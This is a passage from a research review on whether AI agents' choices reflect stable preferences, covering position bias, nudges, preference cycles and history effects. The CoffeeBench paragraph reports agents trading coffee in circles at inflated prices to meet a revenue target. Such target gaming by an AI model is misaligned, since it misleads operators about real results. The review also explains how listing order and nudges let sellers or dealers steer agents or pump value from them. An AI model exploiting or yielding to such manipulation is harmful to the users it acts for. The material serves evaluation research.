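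The order of questions matters because earlier answers stay in the conversation. When Reusens and colleagues gave their travel assistants three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the implied value of access to a hotel's club rose more than sixfold for Llama 3.3 70B and about tenfold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those examples were evidence of the user's taste, but when a tester asks many questions in one conversation, the model may also treat its own earlier choices as a pattern to follow. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids this.

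### What first place is worth

Let Δ be the pull of one hotel over another because of its features, and c the bonus for being listed first, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing it). Then the log-odds of choosing that hotel are:

listed first: Δ + c
listed second: Δ − c

The average of the two log-odds is Δ, and half their difference is c. If Δ is 0.5 and c is 1, the model has an 82% chance of choosing the hotel when the hotel comes first and a 38% chance when it comes second.

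Reusens and colleagues showed their assistants 240 pairs of rooms in both orders, at HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They left out four smaller models, partly because these tended to choose the first room regardless of what it offered. For the larger models, dividing c by the weight on each dollar gives the value of first place in dollars. This was roughly HK$660 to HK$960 a night for Llama 3.3 70B and HK$100 to HK$150 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. The first room was always labelled A, so these figures can't separate a preference for first place from a preference for the letter.

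In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) ran a similar test on 28 models, using real hotels in New York. Five small open-weight models took the first-listed hotel 88 to 100% of the time. When Kireyev raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, four of the five still took the first hotel at least 89% of the time, and the fifth chose almost without regard to the hotels' features. Such choices don't reveal a preference about hotels, and whoever sets the listing order can largely determine which hotel these models book.

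### Shelf position and close choices

More capable models compare the products, but position can still affect their choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. Using a statistical model fitted to the choices, the researchers estimated that, among eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would have a 4.5% chance of choosing the one in the bottom right corner and a 23 to 27% chance of choosing one in the middle of the top row.

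A seller could raise the price by this factor on moving to the top row without losing sales:

exp( weight on the top row / weight on the logarithm of price )

For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product to the top row offset a price increase by a factor of exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset an increase of only 17%. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, which persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. But when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

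An agent that is indifferent between two products can harmlessly use their position to break the tie. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check whether agents use position like this. The agents looked at two products in a web shop and put one in the cart. The ratings and prices differed in one set of pairs, only the ratings were equal in another, and both were equal in a third. The table shows how many percentage points a product's chance of being chosen rose when the agent viewed it first.

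| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product almost regardless of what it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like an agent breaking ties, since order had a large effect when ratings and prices were equal but hardly any otherwise. These were not perfect ties, because the products still had different names and descriptions. People were tested only on pairs that differed in rating or price, and the effect of order was 4 points, which was not statistically clear.

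This complicates matched-state tests, because a small effect of the past is easiest to detect when the options are nearly equal, which is also when their order can matter most.

### Taking the first offer

In a market, the order of options can also depend on when offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulation in which customers' agents search for restaurants, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents and pay for one of their proposals. The paper reports a bias towards accepting early proposals, and Kireyev estimates that this gives a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

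Arrival order is part of the history, but a bias toward the first proposal doesn't show that an agent has a preference about arrival order. An agent that accepts the first proposal before the second arrives has only one to choose from, and it may accept because it is impatient or expects nothing better. A matched-state test would hold back every proposal until all had arrived, show them in random order, and vary only the record of which came first.

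*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example which suggests that poor search can produce a similar habit. A selling agent faced three buyers who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent bargained only with the highest opening bidder, who could pay up to $25.40, and never discovered that another buyer could pay $40.11. After reinforcement learning, it tried all three buyers before settling on one. This is only one example, but the trained agent was pursuing a better price, which is a state-based goal.

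### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge is a feature of a choice's presentation that steers people without removing any option. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, published in the journal PNAS, compared 14 models with people in a game designed to measure such effects. The player chooses one of several baskets containing different numbers of each prize. The contents are hidden, and each look at one cell of the table usually costs 2 or 3 points. A basket is worth:

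(points for prize A × number of A) + (points for prize B × number of B) + …

An earlier version of *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) includes an example with five prizes worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. In that example, it makes sense to look first at the row for the 17-point prize.

One nudge offered a default, the basket with the most prizes in total. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the default every time. With a default on offer, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. These models may have been using the default as information rather than obeying it blindly, since it was usually a good basket and accepting it saved the cost of looking.

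Random suggestions are a better test of obedience, although each came with a free look at one of the basket's best cells. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time, while GPT-5, set to reason as little as possible, took it 64% of the time. When the suggestion came after a provisional choice, people took it 25% of the time and GPT-5 took it 13% of the time. Cherep and colleagues point out that the timing doesn't change what the basket is worth. But a player who has already chosen may have paid to look into other baskets, and so may have different information from a player who hasn't. GPT-5's drop from 64% to 13% is therefore not clean evidence that it was attached to its first choice.

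A third nudge cut the cost of looking at one row from 3 points to 1. When that row did not hold the most valuable prize, people still started there 57% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some response to a discount is reasonable because it changes the options themselves, but the value of the prize seemed to have little effect on whether these models took the discount.

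At their usual settings, the stronger reasoning models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ detectably from people on these measures. Reasoning seems to partly explain this. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people. The extra reasoning made the model more than 100 times as expensive to run.

Nudges can also have large effects in ordinary online shops. In the web-shop experiment, phrases such as "best seller" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter raised a product's chance of being chosen by an average of 56 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 when ratings and prices were equal. But when the researchers told the models they tested that the user distrusted expert recommendations, such recommendations had almost no effect. The models had apparently been treating the recommendation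 as evidence of what the user would want. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that nudges also sway agents that use graphical interfaces, across several model families.

### A longer description, an invisible character

Reusens and colleagues also changed the wording of their hotel room descriptions. Adding a passage about beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view almost doubled the view's implied value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Cutting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel club reduced the implied value of club access by almost half for all three models.

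Some of this is due to differences in the facts given rather than in their presentation. A club that serves breakfast is better than one that may not, and a view of the sunset is better than an unspecified view of the harbour. A cleaner test would give the model the same facts about the club in a plain list and in a brochure's prose.

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, since revised to cover newer models, Mohammadi (2024) tested prompt changes that carry no information. Models had to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that a model called Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%, which reversed its preferred answer. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for Gemma 4 12B from 91.5% to 59.3%, a much larger shift (about 2.0 in log-odds,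 compared with 0.37) that left its preferred answer unchanged. Mohammadi picked these cases to show that such shifts can happen, so they don't show how common they are.

To compare many changes at once, Mohammadi used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The rule adds the changes to the prompt one at a time, records how much each shifts the log-odds, and averages over every possible order of adding them. Suppose that a new word alone adds 0.4, a lower price alone adds 1.0, and both together add 0.8 (the figures are invented). Then:

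word: [0.4 + (0.8 − 1.0)] / 2 = 0.1
price: [1.0 + (0.8 − 0.4)] / 2 = 0.7

The shares add up to the joint effect of 0.8. In Mohammadi's experiments on four open-weight models, edits to wording and format could shift choices about as much as a real change in price.

Mohammadi also divided all the credit for a model's answer among the words of the prompt. Across sixteen versions of the flight question, the prices and travel times typically received 8.6% of the credit for Muse Glimmer and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B, the highest of the four models. The 8.6% share doesn't mean that Muse Glimmer mostly ignored the flights. The flight question has four prices and times but 45 other pieces, including an instruction that the model needs in order to answer at all. The method also averages over prompts with most of their words missing, in which a lone price means little. Removing a single price or time from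 the complete question moved Muse Glimmer's answer several times as much as its share suggests.

Mohammadi's test of framing is a stronger warning against relying on one wording. Writing "only $200" is supposed to make the price look small, and in the original question it made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight. But when Mohammadi added "only" to 1,024 versions of the question, it raised that probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. For both Gemma models, it lowered the probability in nearly every version. A single pair of questions about gains and losses could mislead in the same way, so a tester would have to describe the same final sums as gains and as losses in many wordings and check that the effect usually goes in the same direction.

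### Is there a stable ranking underneath?

Repeating the same prompt doesn't remove a presentation effect, because the text causing it stays the same. Rotating the options cancels a constant pull towards one position, but it may still hide the model's preference if the tester records only the more likely answer. In the example above, where Δ is 0.5 and c is 1, that answer is always the hotel listed first, so rotation produces a tie. The tester can recover the preference by averaging the log-odds over both orders, which gives 0.5, or a 62% chance of choosing the better hotel.

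Averaging over paraphrases helps when different wordings shift a model's choices in different directions, as they did with "only" for Muse Glimmer. Averaging can't remove an effect that nearly all the wordings share, as with the Gemma models. It also works better for some models than others. Across paraphrases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's implied prices for hotel features stayed fairly close together, while Llama 3.3 70B's varied widely and were sometimes negative.

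There is good evidence that a model's preferences can be stable even when measurements of them are noisy. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms, the value GPT-4o placed on a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, but access to the club remained the most valuable feature for all three models. Kireyev tried four other prompt formats on six models, and almost every estimate still showed the model favouring lower prices and better reviews. Preferences estimated from pairs of hotels also predicted 42 to 52% of choices among five hotels, compared with 20% by chance. Many models seem to have stable preferences like these, although models that always take the first option do not.

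However, mostly the direction of a preference stays stable, and almost any competent booking agent should prefer a cheaper room with better reviews. The amount models would pay for better reviews was much less stable. At a price of $250 a night, Gemma 2 9B would pay $70 for an extra review point in the original format and $215 when the prompt described a client. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its figure from $1,020 to $147. An agent's history might shift this amount by only a few dollars, so a change of format between the two histories could easily hide that effect or be mistaken for it.

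Matched-state tests therefore need the same set of orders and wordings after each history. If the format adds the same amount to the log-odds in both groups, subtracting one group's log-odds from the other's removes the format's effect, but subtracting percentages doesn't. A history that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a choice raises its probability from 50% to 62% when nothing else favours either option. If a tendency to choose the first option has already raised that probability to 98.2%, the same history raises it only to 98.9%, and a tester comparing percentages could easily conclude that the past made no difference.

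## Do language models show preference cycles, and will they pay for them?

Suppose a model picks X over Y in one conversation, Y over Z in another and Z over X in a third. No ranking of the three options fits these answers. But the model has lost nothing, because it never held any of the options and never paid to exchange one for another. In a costly cycle, a single agent starts with X, pays for each exchange and ends up back at X with less money.

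A model that gives three inconsistent answers won't necessarily do this. A small fee can outweigh a slight preference, and a model that can see its earlier trades may notice that the offers are leading it back to the option it started with.

Economists often calculate hypothetical losses of this kind. In an example from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), with fruit added here for illustration, a shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. When the prices swap, the shopper buys two apples and one pear. Each time, the chosen basket costs $5 and the other would have cost $4. A middleman who sold the shopper the more expensive basket each time, and bought the cheaper one, would make $2 and finish with the stock he started with. But the shopper has not traded in a cycle, and may simply have wanted more pears on the first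 day. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) accordingly describes indices based on such calculations as measuring what an adversary could "in principle" extract.

### Twelve models choosing investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of separate choices. Twelve models chose between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first, and each question was asked in a new session.

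A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. At the standard temperature setting, the scores u_A and u_B fix the odds of the two answers:

P(A) / P(B) = exp(u_A − u_B)

Economists use the same formula for a person who adds random noise to a fixed utility for each option, so Buchanan and Foster read the scores as utilities. They could do this directly for seven open-weight models. For the five proprietary ones, they relied mostly on repeated answers. They then fitted this utility to the choices, where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent:

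V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means aversion to risk. It was positive for every model, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10% and one with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 25%, an investor with Qwen's β would choose the riskier portfolio and one with Ministral's would choose the safer one.

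Six tests checked whether a stable utility could lie behind the choices. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal chances | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
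| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Picks X over Z after picking X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and four of them had no cycles. The other model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857. The test counts only triples in which the model chose A over B and B over C, so guessing would score about 0.5. Haiku's score is based on 25 sampled answers per question, and chance may have decided some close comparisons, though GPT-4o had no cycles with the same number of samples.

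The test was also fairly easy, because in a third of the comparisons given to the open-weight models, one portfolio was better in both respects. More neutral wording lowered Gemma 2 9B's transitivity score from 0.986 to 0.890.

A model can follow a single utility function closely and still show a few preference cycles. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to their formula with β set to 0.0045. On new questions its choices implied a β of 0.00456, but five of the 120 triples that counted were cyclic.

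The independence scores look much worse, but they are hard to compare between models. A score of I means the odds changed by a factor of 2/I − 1. This factor is about 15 for Gemma 4 31B, the lowest scorer, and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, the highest. But one point of utility changes Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. In units of utility, the irrelevant portfolio therefore shifted Gemma's choices by roughly 1.8 points and Llama's by roughly 4, so Gemma's low score partly reflects how strongly its choices respond to utility.

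### How first place can create a cycle

Buchanan and Foster asked each question with the portfolios in both positions and averaged the results before scoring transitivity. Without this correction, position alone can produce a cycle.

Suppose X, Y and Z have utilities of 5, 4.5 and 4. Each point of utility adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing an option, and being listed first adds 1.4. (These are close to the fitted values for Qwen 3 14B.) The log-odds of choosing the first option are then:

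X listed before Y: 0.6 × 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.7
Y listed before Z: 0.6 × 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.7
Z listed before X: 0.6 × (−1) + 1.4 = 0.8

All three are positive, so the model will usually pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Averaging over both positions removes the 1.4 and leaves the ranking X, Y, Z. The apparent cycle would also disappear if X were more than about 2.3 points better than Z.

The open-weight models behaved similarly. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of choices between portfolios designed to be equally good. The 14% figure contradicts a statement by Buchanan and Foster that position matters only when the portfolios are identical.

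The correction is the right way to test whether a model has an underlying ranking, but it doesn't protect a model that trades, because a dishonest dealer can choose the order of every menu. In the example, the differences in utility cancel around the loop, leaving the three bonuses for being listed first. If the model always took the likelier option, the dealer could charge up to 3 × 1.4/0.6 = 7 points of utility per loop.

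Reasoning does not reliably remove the bias either. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the open-weight models explain their reasoning before answering, the effect of position grew in all four.

### Several rankings in one model

Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse act. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, such as disloyalty and physical harm, at six levels of severity. Each pair was shown in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices.

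A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would predict. If the choices in a set's 21 pairs were coin flips, some ranking would fit only about one set in 400. The result may not be much worse than the portfolio results. A set of seven options contains 35 triples, so if cycles occurred independently, a cycle in only 1.5% of triples would put at least one cycle in about 40% of the sets. Real cycles probably cluster, so the true share of triples with cycles may be higher.

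The rankings were unstable. Reversing the order of the stories changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all levels and orders, a single ranking fitted four of the five models. For three of those four, it matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

A model might also switch between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and half-lives of isotopes. They varied the wording, order and labels. In nearly every case, they rejected the hypothesis that the model had one ranking with independent noise. The inconsistency remained when they held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than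 a single ranking did, although one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

A model can fail their test without having cyclic preferences. For example, it fails if it picks X over Y 80% of the time, Y over Z 80% of the time and X over Z only 60% of the time, even though its majority choices all fit the ranking X, Y, Z. Two of the tasks also concern facts, such as which city is larger, and inconsistent answers there reflect unreliable knowledge rather than cyclic preferences.

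Still, a model that mixes rankings could trade in a circle if it switches between them during a conversation. Suppose it uses each of these rankings, from best to worst, a third of the time: XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Then it picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two-thirds of the time. If it draws a new ranking for every trade and the fees are too small to matter, it will go from X to Z to Y and back to X in (2/3)³ of runs, or about 30%. If it keeps one ranking for the whole conversation, it will refuse at least one of the trades.

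### Showing a model its own cycles

In an early experiment, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would choose to remove cycles from their own preferences. They drew 50 random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building game, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card of each pair they would rather have. They then counted every cycle in the answers and asked, in six wordings, whether the model wanted to keep or remove a given cycle.

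GPT-4 showed far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also always chose to remove them, in all six wordings, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. Lucassen and colleagues saw this as a possible warning that if more capable models tend to drop unstable preferences once they examine them, they might also drop the goals their developers gave them.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of a model's inconsistency, because a few changed answers can create or destroy many cycles. Position bias could also have inflated the count. If the count treated the two orders of each pair as separate answers, a model that always picked the first card would have 409 cycles in every set of six. The difference between the models might therefore be partly a difference in position bias.

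GPT-4's answers about removal are also weak evidence of what it would do. GPT-4 was told that its preferences formed a cycle, and many textbooks explain why that is bad, so it may have been repeating a standard answer. Lucassen and colleagues did not report checking afterwards whether its choices between cards had changed.

### Has a model paid to go round?

It is hard to find published experiments that let a language model trade around a loop for money or tokens, or that offer it a move and then the reverse. The most likely exception is a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. According to Andrews, they observe that money pumps, sequences of trades that extract value, can exploit models' intransitive preferences. It is unclear from Andrews's summary whether any model actually made such a series of trades.

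Models have also traded in circles to meet a revenue target. In a simulated coffee market described in *CoffeeBench* (2026), two GPT-6 Astra agents each ran a firm that had to reach $20,000 in revenue. In every run, each firm sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second firm, it turned down the same proposal.

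This loop isn't evidence of cyclic preferences, because the target rewarded each sale and the payments cancelled out, which gave the agents a good reason to keep going around it.

### An experiment that could be run

A proper test needs holdings that matter to the agent. Suppose an agent must answer a set of research questions and pays one credit per search. It starts with 30 credits and one of three similar search tools, X, Y or Z. Before the questions begin, it can exchange X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, at one credit each. An agent that makes all three exchanges ends up with its original tool and three fewer credits for searches. A shorter version has only two exchanges, X for Y and then Y for X.

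Every offer would state the agent's current tool and credits, and "keep" would be listed first in half the runs. In half the runs the agent would see all the offers in advance, since foresight can hide cyclic preferences. The number of offers should be fixed because, as *Money-Pump Arguments* notes, some endless series of offers can exploit even an expected-utility maximiser that doesn't look ahead.

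The most informative comparison is between a continuing context and a fresh one. In the continuing version, the agent makes all its trades in one conversation and can see what it gave up. In the fresh version, each offer goes to a new copy that is told only the current tool, the credits and the offers still to come. A noise baseline would keep the same offers and fees but make X, Y and Z the same tool under three names, and only loops above the baseline rate would count as evidence of preference cycles.

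| Kind of agent | Fresh contexts | Continuing context |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking of tools and credits | No loops above baseline | No loops above baseline |
| Ruled by menu order | Loops when "swap" comes first | Loops when "swap" comes first |
| Cyclic preferences, no foresight | Loops in either menu order | Loops in either menu order |
| New ranking for each conversation | Some loops | No loops |
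| One ranking, but dislikes taking back what it gave up | No loops above baseline | Refuses to return more often than a fresh copy does |

The last row describes a history-dependent preference, which counting loops would miss. To detect it, the tester has to compare how often agents with different histories accept X from the same state, such as holding Y with 28 credits. With 1,000 agents in each group and acceptance near 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4 percentage points. Even a clear gap would need the usual controls for the length and wording of the record.

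### What an absence of cycles shows

If a model's choices contain no cycles, some ranking fits them. This is evidence that the model isn't choosing at random, and Buchanan and Foster's results support that conclusion well for simple portfolios. But the lack of cycles doesn't show that the model's preferences are state-based.

Andrews argues for tests based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which a utility function can explain a set of choices. A model that passes such a test cannot fail any other test of that kind of rationality on the same data. But Buchanan and Foster's data contain no histories, since every question came in a new session. A model that never took back an option it had given up could answer all their questions perfectly, because it would have no earlier choices to act on. It would also never complete a loop in a trading experiment, even if its preferences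 were cyclic.

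## Does an irrelevant past change a choice between the same options?

Suppose a utility company credits Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. Whether Alex behaved well or badly in an unrelated matter last week does not affect whose money it is.

The clearest matched-state test of language models to date is MoralLedger, a benchmark for which La Cava and Tagarelli (2026, *Echoes of Deeds*) wrote 120 decisions like this one. Each prompt casts the model as a named person, reports one thing that person did last week, and then presents the decision with three labelled actions. The past deeds come from a collection that human annotators rated as good, neutral (such as "having an opinion") or bad. The model sees the same decision after a good, a neutral and a bad deed.

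La Cava and Tagarelli converted the model's scores for the three labels into probabilities. They also rotated the labels, so that each action was A, B and C in turn, and averaged the results. If P is the average probability of the most moral action, the effect of a good past is:

P(after a good past) − P(after a neutral past)

The table shows this effect and the corresponding effect of a bad past, in percentage points, for eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The figures come from 120 test pairs, each combining a decision with a set of pasts.

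| Model | Good past | Bad past | Gap between good and bad | Is the gap statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | 15.4 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | 4.3 | No |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | 0.9 | No |
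| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 | No |

An irrelevant past therefore changed what most of these models were likely to choose. The effect was usually small, and even for Gemma 2 9B the gap could plausibly be from 7 to 25 points. A good past generally mattered more than a bad one, which had no statistically clear effect on the probability in any model. When the prompt listed three earlier deeds instead of one, the effect in five models grew steadily with the number of good deeds.

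All eight models are small by current standards, and they had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first. Larger models that reason before deciding might ignore last week's deeds.

### A past, or a part to play?

A mistake about the present state is the least likely of the four rival explanations of a gap here, because the prompt states the decision in full after the record. The wording of the record is harder to rule out. A description of a kind deed is more pleasant than a description of "having an opinion", and pleasant text might make a generous answer more likely whatever it describes.

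La Cava and Tagarelli tested this with pleasant events that had nothing to do with morality. In Gemma 2 9B, a good deed raised the log-odds of the most moral action by 1.04, and a pleasant event by 0.41. But the difference between the two effects was statistically clear in only two of the eight models, OLMo 2 1B and Ministral 8B, where a good past had little effect. In the other six models, much of the effect could come from the tone of the record.

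The study also included a placebo history, in which a different named person had done the good deed. In Gemma 2 9B, this still raised the log-odds by 0.59, more than half of the original effect. In four models, the decision-maker's own deed had a clearly larger effect, but someone else's deed still produced between 44% and 67% of that effect, so a large part of the shift does not depend on whose past it is.

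The part that depends on the person could be a preference about the past, but a simpler explanation is that the model uses the past as information about its role. The prompt tells the model "You are Alex" and asks which action it will take. To play Alex, the model has to infer what Alex is like, and last week's conduct is the only clue it has. People who did something kind last week probably are a little more likely to return €30, even though the past has no bearing on the money.

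A single sentence about character can change a model's behaviour. In Bose's conformity test, Llama 3.3 70B almost never went along with the group without a persona, but often did when a sentence described it as agreeable.

The placebo history can't distinguish role-playing from a preference, because both predict that Alex's own deeds will matter more than a stranger's. Asking what Alex *should* do might distinguish them, because the effect ought to shrink if the model is guessing what Alex would do. Another option is to give Alex the same long, detailed character description in every version, so that one more deed adds almost nothing to it.

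Psychologists find that people sometimes act consistently with their past, sometimes treat a good deed as a licence to be selfish, and sometimes try to make up for a bad one. A model that simply continued the character in the record would behave worse after a bad past, so better behaviour would be evidence that it was making amends. Ministral 8B behaved slightly better after a single bad deed, though the shift may be noise. La Cava and Tagarelli report a similar tendency in Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B when bad deeds accumulated. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a model can also play a repentant character.

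### Adding a good past from the inside

La Cava and Tagarelli also looked for a trace of the past in the models' internal activity. As a transformer processes text, it carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Call this list x. The researchers compared x after good and neutral pasts, with the decision held fixed, and averaged the difference:

d = average of [x(good past) − x(neutral past)]

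The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activity. In 71% to 93% of new pairs, depending on the model, activity after the good past lay further along d than activity after the matching neutral past.

They then gave the models neutral pasts only and added a multiple of d to the activity at every token of the prompt, or subtracted it. Adding d made the most moral action likelier, by up to 17.1 points in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting it made that action less likely, by up to 16.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. In one decision, Gemma 2 2B could hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, for 15 minutes or not at all:

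| Change to the activity | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| d subtracted | 0.9% | 15.4% | 83.7% |
| None | 30.3% | 64.7% | 5.0% |
| d added | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

This is good evidence that d affects the choice and is not just a by-product of reading the record. A direction built from pleasant events without moral content usually had a weaker effect, so tone alone doesn't explain d's effect.

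It is less clear that d represents the past. The researchers tried nearly every layer and kept a direction that moved choices both ways in a separate set of examples, so they selected it for its influence on the decision. In six models, the best place to measure d was the last token before the answer, where the activity also reflects the options. In seven of the eight models, adding d had a larger effect than an actual good past. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the good past added only 3.2 points. A direction that meant "this person is generous" would behave this way too, so the results fit the role-playing explanation at least as well as they fit a preference about last week.

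The activity in OLMo 2 7B distinguished good pasts from neutral ones in 75% of pairs, but a good past had no clear effect on the model's choices.

### Does writing an essay change a model's mind?

MoralLedger uses a character's past, whereas a better-known experiment tested the effect of GPT-4o's own past. That experiment measured an opinion rather than a choice between options. Psychologists have long found that people who agree to argue for a view they don't hold often move towards it afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to do so.

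In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. The model then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

Writing an essay changed GPT-4o's average rating of Putin. In a study with 900 runs, half of the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The other half said it could choose freely which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers. The table shows how far its average rating differed from the matching control group's, in standard deviations of all the ratings.

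| Essay | Ordered to write it | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The essay accounts for most of the shift, and offering GPT-4o a choice made the shift about a third larger. Lehr and colleagues accepted that favourable text in the context might lead to more favourable text, but argued that this couldn't explain the effect of choice. Better essays didn't seem to explain it either, because the effect remained after they adjusted for another model's ratings of the essays. They concluded that GPT-4o behaves as if it had something like a human sense of self.

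Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the basic experiment three times and varied who supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay even when the user had provided it. This shift therefore doesn't require the model to be the author, unlike Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its own earlier answer. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answered that they had never suggested the model was sentient and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

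The critique is convincing about the basic shift, which looks like ordinary sensitivity to text in the context. It doesn't explain the effect of choice, which the three repetitions didn't test. But that effect may have another cause, because the two prompts differed in wording as well as in the freedom they offered, and GPT-4o was surely trained on text about the original experiments. A tester could offer a choice in half the runs, then replace the model's essay in every run with one labelled as the user's. If the offer still enlarged the shift, the reason could not be the model's attachment to an essay it had chosen to write.

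### Fifty agents and a changing price

History also matters when agents have to predict each other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied a game in which each agent decides whether to join something, such as a conference, that is worth more when more people join. An agent's payoff from joining is:

θ + βN − p

Here θ is what joining is worth to the agent if no one else joins, N is the number of others who join, β is the value the agent gets from each of them, and p is the price. Suppose scholars 1 to 6 each have a θ equal to their number, β is 0.5 and the price is 4.4. If scholars 3 to 6 attend, scholar 3 gains 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 and is right to go. Scholar 2 would get 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4 and is right to stay at home. So if everyone expects four people to attend, four will. Economists call this a fulfilled expectation equilibrium. It depends only on the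 present price and the payoffs, so earlier prices don't affect it.

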